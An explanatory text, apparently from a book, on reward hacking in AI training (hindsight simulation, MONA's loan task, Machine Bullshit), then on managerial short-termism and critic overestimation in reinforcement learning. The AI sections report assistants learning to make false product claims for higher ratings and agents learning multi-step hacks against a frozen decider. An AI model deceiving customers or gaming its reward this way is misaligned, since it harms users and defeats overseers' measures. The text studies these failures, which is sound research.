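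Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer and any other television is worth nothing. After the false claim, the customer expects to gain $2{,}000 - 1{,}010 = \$990$ from buying B. After the honest answer, they expect to gain $2{,}000 - 1{,}438 = \$562$ from buying C. Foresight feedback therefore scores the false claim higher. If a simulator gives B a 30 per cent chance of having 8K resolution, the expected gain from buying it is $600 - 1{,}010 = -\$410$, so hindsight feedback scores the honest answer higher.

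The simulator need not be accurate for this to work. If it wrongly gave B a 60 per cent chance, it would value buying B at $190, and the honest answer would still score higher. The false claim would score higher only if the simulator put the chance above about 79 per cent. But if the simulator took the assistant's claim in the conversation as true, it would put the chance at 100 per cent, value the purchase at $990 and reward the lie again.

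RLHS keeps the simulator's belief separate, which removes the assistant's incentive to mislead the simulator but doesn't correct errors the simulator already has. If the simulator mistakenly gave B a 90 per cent chance, the assistant would learn to sell B without having influenced the simulator. This is the optimiser's curse again, since training selects whatever the simulator overrates.

### Training the assistants

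Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each conversation offered three options with a price and eight features. The assistants were two small Meta language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcome, then judged which shop in each pair of conversations had served the customer better. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and tested the assistants on 1,200 other scenarios.

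They measured true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In the television example, C scores 1 and A scores $1{,}438/1{,}860 = 0.77$.

The results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to the same scale, were:

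| | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate ratings** | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| **RLHS, larger model as simulator** | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| **RLHS, assistant's own model as simulator** | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but would have been better off buying nothing. Their satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell. Using the assistant's own, weaker model as the simulator reduced utility somewhat but kept most of the benefit, which supports the claim that the simulator can be imperfect.

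These figures come from a policy-gradient method in which the assistant keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. When Liang and colleagues used a method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, true utility with immediate ratings fell only to −0.51. An assistant that can keep trying new answers against the reward model finds more ways to inflate its score.

In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate ratings again raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while RLHS raised true utility. The shopping assistants also behaved differently on tests unrelated to shopping. On tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after RLHS.

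In a follow-up experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how ordinary training had affected the assistant's honesty by controlling what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product. When the model did not know whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, these false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The study also measured the model's beliefs with multiple-choice questions, and concluded that training had changed what the model said much more than what it believed. Better product information would therefore not have fixed the problem.

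### What people thought afterwards

Simulated customers might be easier to please than real ones, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other with RLHS. Each person had one shopping task and a required feature. They could ask about the feature or the price, read an answer the assistant had written earlier, and then choose whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers also said whether they would keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

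| | Immediate ratings | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the outcome (out of 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the outcome (out of 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret** | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings given before the outcome would have seen no real difference between the two assistants. These ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the RLHS assistant but not for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, so training on the ratings seems to have made them uninformative.

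The study was limited in that nobody spent their own money and the "outcome" was a message about a single feature. Participants tested the finished assistants, but the training feedback came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked that model against human shoppers in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for shopping, where the customer has one clear requirement, but less so for advice on a career or a marriage.

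### Outcomes that the judge never sees

Waiting for an outcome helps only if the outcome reveals what went wrong. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $770 and $950 both had them, but the RLHS assistant said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. In hindsight the purchase looked fine, because the racks were adjustable and the customer never learned that the cheaper model had them too.

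This happened with partial hindsight, in which the judge sees only some of the consequences, as in real life. The paper also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the judge sees everything, including how the other choices would have turned out. Real outcomes can't provide this, because a buyer sees only how their own choice turned out.

Some people never discover that they were misled. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users rated these conversations above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted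 and then regretting it, but above average when users had adopted a false belief.

The low ratings are partly a result of case selection, because the researchers often identified those cases from expressions of regret. The high ratings are more worrying if we hope that time will correct feedback, because a user who still believes something false will also give a favourable rating next year. A simulated outcome could work better than a real one here, because it could show the judge a consequence that the user would never have noticed.

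Slow consequences are another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees $N$ further steps, the part they miss can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This is a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest difference there could be. With a discount factor of 0.9, a judge who sees 20 further steps can miss up to 11 per cent of it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same judge can miss up to 81 per cent. The simulation therefore has to run much longer when distant consequences matter, and its own errors have longer to build up.

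### The reply from the researchers behind MONA

In response to this proposal, Farquhar and colleagues agree that hindsight feedback addresses flattery but worry that it brings back hacks that take several steps. Their evidence comes from the loan task, in which a model prepared a document without a certain fact and then made a decision from that document alone. The task was designed so that decisions relying on the missing fact earned a higher measured reward, although the developers did not want such decisions.

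MONA kept the fact from affecting the decisions when approval came from a judge who looked only at the document. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the judge with a rolled-out outcome. A frozen model read each document and made a decision, and the score of that decision became the approval. The model being trained soon learned to prepare documents that led the frozen model to rely on the fact. When the researchers changed only the fact in the original applications, the decisions changed too.

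The training was still myopic, in that the model got no credit for its later steps. A frozen model now made the decisions, so the model being trained could not coordinate with its later self. But it could still learn how the frozen model would react, which was enough.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways to simulate an outcome. If the overseer finishes the task in the simulator, the agent gains nothing from a hack that the overseer would almost never complete, but it may learn to nudge the overseer into completing one by accident. If the agent finishes the task, a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator is slightly safer, because the agent has no reason to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight feedback to improve as simulators become more accurate.

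### Where the two camps disagree

The two experiments are compatible. Waiting for the measured outcome helped in the shop, because the outcome was right and the customer's forecast was wrong. It did harm in the loan task, where the judge's forecast was good enough but the measured outcome was wrong. A developer who knew whether the forecast or the measured outcome was more reliable would know when to give feedback.

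The camps differ partly because they have different systems in mind. Liang and colleagues are concerned with assistants that give advice in a single conversation, where inflated ratings are already a documented problem. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with future agents that carry out long plans people cannot follow. They designed tasks to produce their examples of multi-step hacks, so these examples are weaker evidence of how common such hacks are than OpenAI's experience is for flattery. However, hacks that people can't detect would also go unreported.

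They also disagree about detection. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within a single step are usually easier to catch, provided that developers keep each step small enough to judge accurately. They would leave flattery to other methods, such as tools that help people check an AI system's work. The 200 shoppers rated a misleading assistant as highly as an honest one, but an overseer with the table of product features would have caught the problem at once. Detection therefore depends largely on whether such a table exists. Nobody has one for a question like whether to change careers, so an overseer would have to wait for the outcome or simulate it.

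The hardest disagreement to settle is whether developers can prevent the agent from influencing the simulator. Liang and colleagues can hide the conversation from the part of the simulator that predicts the world, but not from the simulated customer, who has to read the advice before acting on it. That customer is in the same position as the frozen model in the loan task. This did little harm in the shop, because the assistant could persuade the customer to buy a television but could not change whether the television had 8K resolution. The danger comes when the agent can influence the simulated person and the measure of the outcome is also wrong.

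Suppose an agent disables a sensor, as in the previous section's example, and receives a measured reward of 8 for work worth 2. A judge who sees only the simulated score will approve, but not one who also sees the disabled sensor in the simulation and understands what it means. Hindsight is therefore safer when the judge can see what happened in the simulation as well as the score.

Nobody has yet measured how much information about outcomes an approval signal can contain before hacking returns. Heath tried, but the agents had too little training for the results to be conclusive.

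Simulators of people are getting better. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones and uses the differences to improve the description of each user. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a policy against a frozen simulator that predicts how users will respond, including the comments they will write. That simulator is more accurate with a longer history of the user's behaviour. But engagement is an immediate reaction, so even a perfect simulation of it would have the same flaw as a real rating given too early.

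### Rewarding a forecaster for being right

Real outcomes can replace simulated ones without any waiting if they have already happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast news events whose results were already known to the researchers but not to the model. For each event, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that the event would happen. Its reward was the log score,

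$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The model made four forecasts for each event, and training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the four.

A separate, frozen language model read later news and judged what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes could add noise to the reward, but the forecaster could not cause them. RLHS requires the same kind of separation from its simulator.

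Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 events. They tested it on later questions, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, training reduced its average squared error from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model from the same family about seven times its size. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happen, fell by about half.

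This reward gives the forecaster no reason to be optimistic. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent expects a score of −0.61, while one who says 90 per cent expects a lower score of −0.76. But if the event is the success of an agent's project, and the agent's reward is the forecast itself, raising the forecast from 70 to 90 per cent increases the agent's reward by 0.2, whether or not the project has become more likely to succeed.

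Unlike most agents, the forecaster also could not affect the events it predicted, because they were already over, so it could not improve its score by making the world more predictable. And one known result is enough to score every possible forecast of an event, whereas an agent that chooses between projects A and B learns only how the chosen project turned out. It needs a second attempt or a simulation to find out about the other.

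A model trained on past events could supply that simulation, and its record would be evidence that it forecasts well. But nobody involved in those events was trying to get a high forecast from the model. An agent rewarded on the model's forecasts would have a reason to look for projects that the model forecasts too favourably, and a good record on ordinary events would not show how many such projects there are.

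## How far managers cut investment when the share price matters

Stein predicted that managers who are about to sell shares will sacrifice investments that investors cannot see. This is hard to check from company records, because pay, prospects and investment tend to move together. A chief executive who privately expects a bad year may sell shares and cancel projects for that reason, not to raise the share price. A board that sees few investment opportunities ahead may pay its managers in shares they can sell soon, but the lack of opportunities, not the form of pay, would then explain the low investment.

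Even if the pay causes the cuts, they may be good for the company. Jensen thought many managers wasted money on expansion, and a manager who stops wasting it raises both the share price and the company's true value. Researchers can see how much a company invests, but they rarely learn what a cancelled project would have earned. The evidence that concern for the share price changes investment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these changes destroy value.

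### What finance chiefs say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, at 401 American companies and held 20 interviews. When asked what their company might do if profits looked likely to fall short of the quarter's target, 79.9 per cent said it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3 per cent said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9 per cent said it might change its accounting assumptions. One interviewee explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot readily challenge decisions made in the ordinary course of business. Stein's manager likewise keeps honest accounts but harms the company through business decisions.

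Another question put a price on the sacrifice. A project would earn 16 per cent at a company whose investors require 12 per cent, and it is no riskier than the rest of the business. It would also take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share. Stock market analysts, who publish forecasts of company profits, expect $1.90 on average. The executives gave the chance that their company would go ahead:

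| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average chance of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is worth accepting in every row. The chance that executives accept it drops by 21 points when doing so would turn a met forecast into a missed one. Graham and colleagues expected the chance to recover in the last row, where the company will miss the forecast anyway, but it was lowest there. Executives seem to care about every cent of earnings as well as the target, which fits Stein's model, where any rise in earnings raises the share price. But they seem to sacrifice much less than the manager in the earlier example, who turned down hidden investments returning as much as 175 per cent, perhaps because a single project is easier to explain to investors than a gradual change in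 client service.

When asked why earnings targets matter, 86.3 per cent of executives said that meeting them builds credibility with investors, and 82.2 per cent said it supports the share price. Only 40.1 per cent mentioned employees' bonuses. Interviewees said investors expect any well-run company to be able to find an extra cent or two of earnings per share, so they read a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. An honest manager in Stein's model has a similar problem, because investors assume that every manager inflates earnings and therefore undervalue a company that doesn't.

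In this survey, 78 per cent of executives were willing to give up value for smoother earnings. Later papers often cite the figure as the share who would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets, which is a related but different aim.

The survey measured beliefs and hypothetical choices, and only 10.4 per cent of the executives approached took part. Graham and colleagues thought people would be reluctant to admit to destroying value, so the true figures might be higher. But the executives may have been only mildly reluctant, since most defended such sacrifices as less harmful than the market's severe reaction to a missed earnings target.

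### Shares that vest on a schedule set years earlier

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked for a source of short-term pressure that does not depend on a company's current prospects. Executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until a vesting date. Most grants take three to five years to vest in full.

The paper starts from a manager's wealth in quarter $q$, which standard models write as

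$$W_q = S_q + \alpha_q\Big[\omega_q P_q + \sum_{s\ge1} \mathbb{E}\big(\omega_{q+s}P_{q+s}\big)\Big]$$

where $S_q$ is salary, $\alpha_q$ is the number of shares the manager owns, $P_q$ is the share price and $\omega_q$ is the fraction of the shares sold this quarter. That fraction is Stein's $\pi$. The manager's interest in this quarter's price is therefore $\alpha_q\omega_q P_q$, the value of the shares they expect to sell. An executive who owns $50 million of shares and will keep them all gains nothing from a temporary rise in the price. One who owns $2 million and will sell half gains $100,000 from a rise of 10 per cent. Earlier studies had mostly measured total holdings, which may be why they disagreed about whether shares encourage managers to manipulate earnings.

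Actual share sales are not a good measure either. An executive may sell because of private bad news, which would also explain a cut in investment. Or they may sell because they unexpectedly need cash, in which case the sale cannot have influenced their earlier decisions.

Vesting dates avoid both problems. Executives know the dates in advance and can prepare for them. Vesting also leads to sales, because executives want to spread their risk and may owe tax on the new shares. Many must also keep a minimum number of vested shares, so when more vest, they can sell some. Most importantly, the board set the schedule years earlier, when it could hardly have known which quarter would bring poor investment opportunities. Economists call such a variable an instrument, meaning that it affects the suspected cause, here planned sales, and should have no other connection with the outcome.

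Edmans and colleagues used it in two steps,

$$\text{sales}_q = a_1 + b_1\,\text{vesting}_q + \dots$$

$$\Delta\text{investment}_q = a_2 + b_2\,\widehat{\text{sales}}_q + \dots$$

where the hat marks the sales that the first equation predicts from vesting, and the dots stand for controls such as past share returns, cash, debt and the executive's other pay. The controls also include a separate constant for each company, so the method compares a company's heavy vesting quarters with its own light ones.

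The data covered 26,724 quarterly observations of American chief executives, mostly from 2006 to 2010. An average of $785,000 in equity vested each quarter, though none vested in 62 per cent of quarters. When vesting was one standard deviation higher, the executive sold $140,000 more equity in the same quarter, 16 per cent above the average. Annualised growth in research and net capital spending was also lower, by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets. This equals 11 per cent of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year at a company of median size.

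When Edmans and colleagues compared investment with executives' actual share sales, without using vesting, they found almost no effect. They think unplanned sales hid it. An outsider who looked only at what executives sold would have missed the link between share sales and investment cuts.

The evidence is weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five estimates for the level were negative, but only two were statistically significant, one of them weakly. Managers may find it easier to hire fewer new researchers than to dismiss current ones.

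### Whether the lost investment was worth making

Boards might still have arranged for shares to vest when they expected investment opportunities to decline. But Edmans and colleagues still found the effect when they counted only grants made at least two years earlier, when boards would have found it harder to forecast a particular quarter.

They also considered whether vesting made managers more efficient. If it had, managers should have cut waste elsewhere too, but production costs, operating expenses and sales growth did not improve. The cuts were concentrated at companies with less attentive shareholders. In one comparison, the estimated effect was $-0.437$ at companies with few institutional investors and a statistically insignificant $-0.069$ at companies with many. This is consistent with Tong and Zhang's finding that the market reacted negatively to research cuts only at companies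 with sophisticated investors.

Younger chief executives cut investment less around the time their equity vests, at least on one of the two broadest measures. Edmans and colleagues reason that younger managers have longer careers ahead in which a bad investment decision could hurt them. Narayanan's model seems to predict the opposite, because experienced managers have less reputation left to build. The two ideas are compatible, because the vesting study measures pressure from share sales, and young managers may face less of that pressure but more pressure to prove themselves.

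Some of the lost investment returned over the next three quarters, though the evidence for this was uneven. This suggests that managers had put off projects they thought worth doing, rather than cutting waste. It also means the cuts cost shareholders less than if the projects had been cancelled. Suppose a $10 million project would earn 16 per cent a year for ever and shareholders require 12 per cent. The project is worth $3.3 million more than it costs. Cancelling it loses all of that, while starting it three months late loses about $90,000, unless a competitor takes the opportunity first.

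Companies publish a quarter's profits only after the quarter ends, so a manager who wants to sell shares during the quarter must release good news before then. Edmans and colleagues found that in quarters when many shares vested, analysts raised their profit forecasts more and companies gave more positive guidance about earnings. The share price rose by an average of 2.5 per cent when companies gave such guidance. Executives sold an average of $958,414 of shares in the following 20 trading days, so the guidance earned them about $24,000.

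This is a small reward for changing a company's investment plans, but Edmans and colleagues reply that executives have taken greater risks for similar sums. The median gain from well-timed option grants in the 1990s was about $16,500 to $23,300 in 2008 dollars, and researchers later traced much of that timing to illegal backdating. Executives can also raise the price before selling in ways other than issuing guidance.

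### Whether investors are fooled

*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, tested how investors respond when a chief executive has a reason to inflate earnings. It sorted executives into thirds by how much of their equity was vesting and measured share returns over the three days around each earnings announcement.

Meeting or beating the analysts' forecast brought an average return of 2.46 per cent. Moving up by one third in vesting reduced that return by 1.22 percentage points, even for the same earnings surprise. Missing the forecast brought a loss of about 3.6 per cent, which the same move in vesting reduced by 0.5 percentage points. Investors seem to have discounted good results from managers who had a reason to inflate them, and to have given some credit to managers who had the same reason but missed the forecast anyway.

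Stein's model implies this if investors know which managers are about to sell, and in that model the discount does not remove the incentive to inflate.

The accepted article leaves this test out of its main text and gives no reason. It keeps a related finding that a company with one standard deviation more vesting equity was 4 percentage points more likely to meet its forecast or beat it by no more than a cent, from a baseline of 11.1 per cent. The company was no more likely to beat the forecast by a wide margin. The market test covered all results at or above the forecast, so it does not show that investors were especially suspicious of results that only just met or beat it. Investors also could not always calculate how much equity would vest, and the test assumes that they could at least guess which third the amount fell in. The test is useful evidence that investors allow for inflation,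 but it is weaker than the evidence that investment falls.

### An accounting rule that released options early

The vesting study assumes that no hidden factor links old grants to new opportunities. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, instead used variation created by a new American accounting rule, FAS 123-R, which would make companies count unvested options as an expense. Hundreds of companies avoided the expense by letting the options vest before the rule took effect, which also allowed executives to profit sooner from a high share price.

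The rule's start date for each company depended on when its financial year ended. According to *The Effect of Managerial Short-Termism on Corporate Investment* (2013), an earlier version of the same research, companies whose years ended in June or later had to comply in 2005, and more than 700 companies let options vest early. Few companies would have chosen their year-end with this rule in mind, so Ladika and Sautner treat the timing as almost random. After the early vesting, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings, and then sold more shares.

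The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement matters. The timing of the accounting change did not depend on any one company's opportunities, although companies chose whether to release the options.

The rule also affected whether chief executives stayed. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the proportion who left voluntarily rose from 5 to 21 per cent after early vesting, because they forfeited fewer options by leaving. An executive who expects to leave within a year has little reason to care about a project that pays off in five, even if they sell no shares, so expected departures may explain some of the fall in investment. This would harm shareholders about as much, but a rule that only limited share sales would not prevent it.

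### Returns after buybacks and acquisitions

In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019) examined whether short-term incentives destroy value. They studied companies that bought back their own shares or announced acquisitions between 2006 and 2015, because the results of these decisions are easier to see than those of cancelled projects. Both were slightly more common when the chief executive had more equity vesting. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given quarter by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 37.5 per cent, and the chance of an acquisition by 0.6 points, from 15.8 per cent.

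The researchers then compared later share returns, after allowing for returns elsewhere in the market. One standard deviation more vesting changed annualised returns by:

| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Two quarters around the event** | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| **First year after** | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| **Second year after** | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| **Third year after** | | −0.73% |
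| **Fourth year after** | | −0.62% |

These returns help measure a buyback's value even if the buyback did not cause them. A company that buys its own shares just before they fall has overpaid, at the expense of the shareholders who keep theirs. Executives also tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation for buybacks, that the shares were cheap.

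An acquisition is large enough to affect later returns directly. In June 2012 the software company Bazaarvoice bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the purchase on competition grounds, and the share price later fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the deal would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they probably knew a lawsuit was likely.

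Accounting records suggest that the problem extends beyond that one case. Companies that made acquisitions when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting were more likely to later write down the premium they had paid. Edmans and colleagues take this as a sign that the executives had overpaid.

These managers spent too much on acquisitions, which are visible investments of unknown quality, the kind that Bebchuk and Stole expected managers to overdo. The later losses also don't fit Stein's model. Investors in that model allow correctly for inflated earnings, so nobody could predict from a manager's vesting schedule that the shares would do badly. Here the price seems to have been too high at first. The 2013 test suggested that investors allow for inflated earnings, but they may do so only in part, or may judge earnings better than acquisitions.

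### When a cut is good news

Not every research cut made to meet a forecast leads to poor returns. In Aghamolla, Fang and Fu's signalling model, managers of strong companies underinvest to show that a setback is temporary. Aghamolla and colleagues tested the model using a mutual fund scandal. In September 2003, American regulators began investigating several families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that were not involved. Aghamolla and colleagues measured each company's exposure to a price fall unrelated to its business by the fraction of its shares these funds held.

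Exposed companies were more likely to both cut research and meet or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts. One standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of doing both by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.2 per cent. Investors responded well to these results. Over the next twelve quarters, the exposed companies that cut research also earned higher returns than similar companies whose troubles were more likely to last.

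The paper therefore warns against treating every research cut near an earnings target as harmful. It does not show that the cuts made the companies more productive, and in its own model the cuts reduce investment below the efficient level. A share price depressed by forced selling would probably recover anyway, so the higher returns are better evidence that these companies were strong than that cutting research helped them. Managers with more reason to care about the short-term price were also more likely to use the signal, so signalling and myopia can occur in the same company.

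### Listed and private companies

Vesting studies compare different levels of pressure. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) makes a larger comparison, between listed American companies and similar private ones, which have no share price. It assumes that private companies with few owners face less short-term pressure. The data on private companies covered about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

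Listed companies invested substantially less than unlisted ones and responded less to changes in their investment opportunities, even though a listing makes it easier to raise money. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as we would expect if concern for the share price caused it.

But companies choose whether to list, and researchers can match them only on observable characteristics. A company might list as its fastest growth is ending, and invest less for that reason. The answer may also depend on the data and the kind of investment. Naomi Feldman and co-authors, using American corporate tax returns, found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies in their data also shifted investment towards research after listing. Access to the stock market may help companies pay for risky research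 that a bank would not finance, even if managers then trim some of it to meet a forecast. Comparing listed and private companies measures these effects together, so finding that listed companies invest more does not rule out a harmful incentive.

### What it costs the economy

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, tried to estimate the total cost of short-termism. He first compared companies whose profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies whose profits just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met forecasts, and their number of new patents over the next four years grew 23 per cent less. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Managers might spare it because accounting rules require companies to subtract research spending from profits at once but spread the cost of equipment over several years.

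Managers had reasons to care about the forecast. Those who just met it earned 3.6 per cent more than those who just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the following year. Terry uses these gaps to detect manipulation. He does not present any of them as the effect of meeting a forecast, because managers influence whether they meet it.

Adding up the gaps in research spending between companies that meet the forecast and companies that miss it doesn't give the total damage. Some managers cut research and still miss the forecast through bad luck, so both groups may be spending too little, and comparing them hides the cuts they share. In Terry's simulations, when managers knew less about their final profits, the gap at the forecast shrank but the total damage grew, because managers made cautious cuts everywhere.

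To estimate the total, he built a model of the economy in which managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if left alone. Boards respond by penalising managers who miss the forecast. In a simplified version, a manager spends on research until its return, per dollar, equals

$$1 - \phi + \theta f$$

where $\phi$ is the private pleasure the manager gets from a dollar of research, $\theta$ is the penalty for missing the forecast and $f$ is how much the dollar raises the chance of missing it. Terry estimated $\phi$ at about 0.09 and the average of $\theta f$ at about 0.024. The manager therefore acts as if a dollar of research cost 93 cents. Boards stop short of correcting this fully, because a harsher penalty would lead to more damaging cuts by managers close to the forecast.

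On these estimates, removing the pressure would lower the average company's value by 1.25 per cent, but it would raise annual economic growth by 0.047 percentage points and make people better off by the equivalent of 1.1 per cent more consumption. Research that lowers a company's own value can still benefit the economy because other companies build on it without paying for it. Under other assumptions and samples, the benefit to consumers ranged from 0.37 to 1.47 per cent.

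Terry's earlier estimates differed by more than that. The 2017 draft, also called *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, estimated the loss of growth at 0.1 percentage points a year, about twice the published figure. In a column for VoxEU, the economics site, Terry wrote that short-term pressure lowered the average company's value by about 1 per cent, whereas in the published model it raises value. The cuts in research spending near earnings forecasts are consistent with either result.

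Sceptics cite evidence from the economy as a whole. The economist Steven Kaplan notes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If companies had been neglecting investment, he argues, profits should have suffered by now, but they have stayed high. The legal scholar Mark Roe adds that corporate research spending has risen. Aghamolla and colleagues cite Kaplan in calling the debate unsettled, and describe the losses that followed buybacks and acquisitions as modest.

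Kaplan's and Roe's evidence is hard to reconcile with a collapse in long-term investment, but the loss Terry estimates would barely show up in it. If growth were 0.047 percentage points lower each year, the economy would be about 1.6 per cent smaller after 35 years, and profits and research could both still have grown strongly. At the other extreme, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time. Their survey can show that companies commonly sacrifice value to hit targets, but executives' answers to hypothetical questions are a poor basis for estimating the total value lost.

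The vesting studies cannot measure the total either, although they give the best evidence that share sales affect investment. They compare a company with itself at different times, so they would find no effect if its managers sacrificed the same amount every quarter, as Stein's manager does every year. To estimate the total, researchers would need to know how the same managers would invest if the share price never mattered to them. Terry assumes that they would spend too much on research. If they would instead spend about the right amount, short-term pressure harms their own shareholders as well as everyone else.

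## What happens when a policy is trained on a learned critic

A short program can check a policy's answers to arithmetic puzzles, so experiments on these puzzles can track both a learned critic's estimate and the true value. In one experiment, the critic's predictions rose to near certainty while the policy's success rate fell from 78 per cent to zero. In another, a policy trained for over 300 steps with a critic as its only reward did about as well as one trained on checked answers.

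### Critics that overrate the best-looking action

Reinforcement learning researchers first studied this problem as a fault in how critics learn. In a method called Q-learning, the critic predicts the value of each action the agent could take. Its training target includes the highest of its own predictions for the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the highest of several noisy predictions is usually too high. If $n$ actions are equally good and each prediction has an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest prediction is too high by an average of

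$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

which is half of $\varepsilon$ for three actions and 0.8 of it for nine. This is the optimiser's curse again, except that the critic then learns from the inflated figure and passes it back to earlier states.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces the bias by using one critic to pick the action and another to rate it, since the two are less likely to share an error. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that critics also overestimate when a separate policy is trained to maximise their predictions. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the training target. It updates the policy less often than the critics, so that the critics can become more accurate before the policy changes again. It also adds a little noise to the actions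 in the target, which smooths out narrow peaks in the critics' predictions. All these methods keep correcting the critic with rewards that the agent has actually received, which can't happen if the critic is frozen.

### Climbing the gradient of a frozen critic

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) compares frozen and refit critics. The policy is a flow language model, which starts with random numbers in every position of the answer and refines all the positions together, instead of writing one token after another. Most of the experiments use 64 refinement steps. The model turns the numbers into words only at the end.

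A program then marks the answer right or wrong. The mark gives no direction for improving the numbers, because a slight change to them usually leaves the words the same. The researchers therefore train a critic to predict, from a half-refined answer, whether the final answer will be right. This prediction changes smoothly with the numbers, so the algorithm can work out which change to the policy would raise it fastest:

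$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the half-refined answer and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. The slope of the critic sets the direction of this update, whereas in the policy-gradient formula from the first section, an estimate of how good an action was only scales the update. The true outcome affects the update only through what the critic has learned about it. The policy actually maximises the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, which are 0 for an even chance and about 3 for a 95 per cent chance, and have no upper limit.

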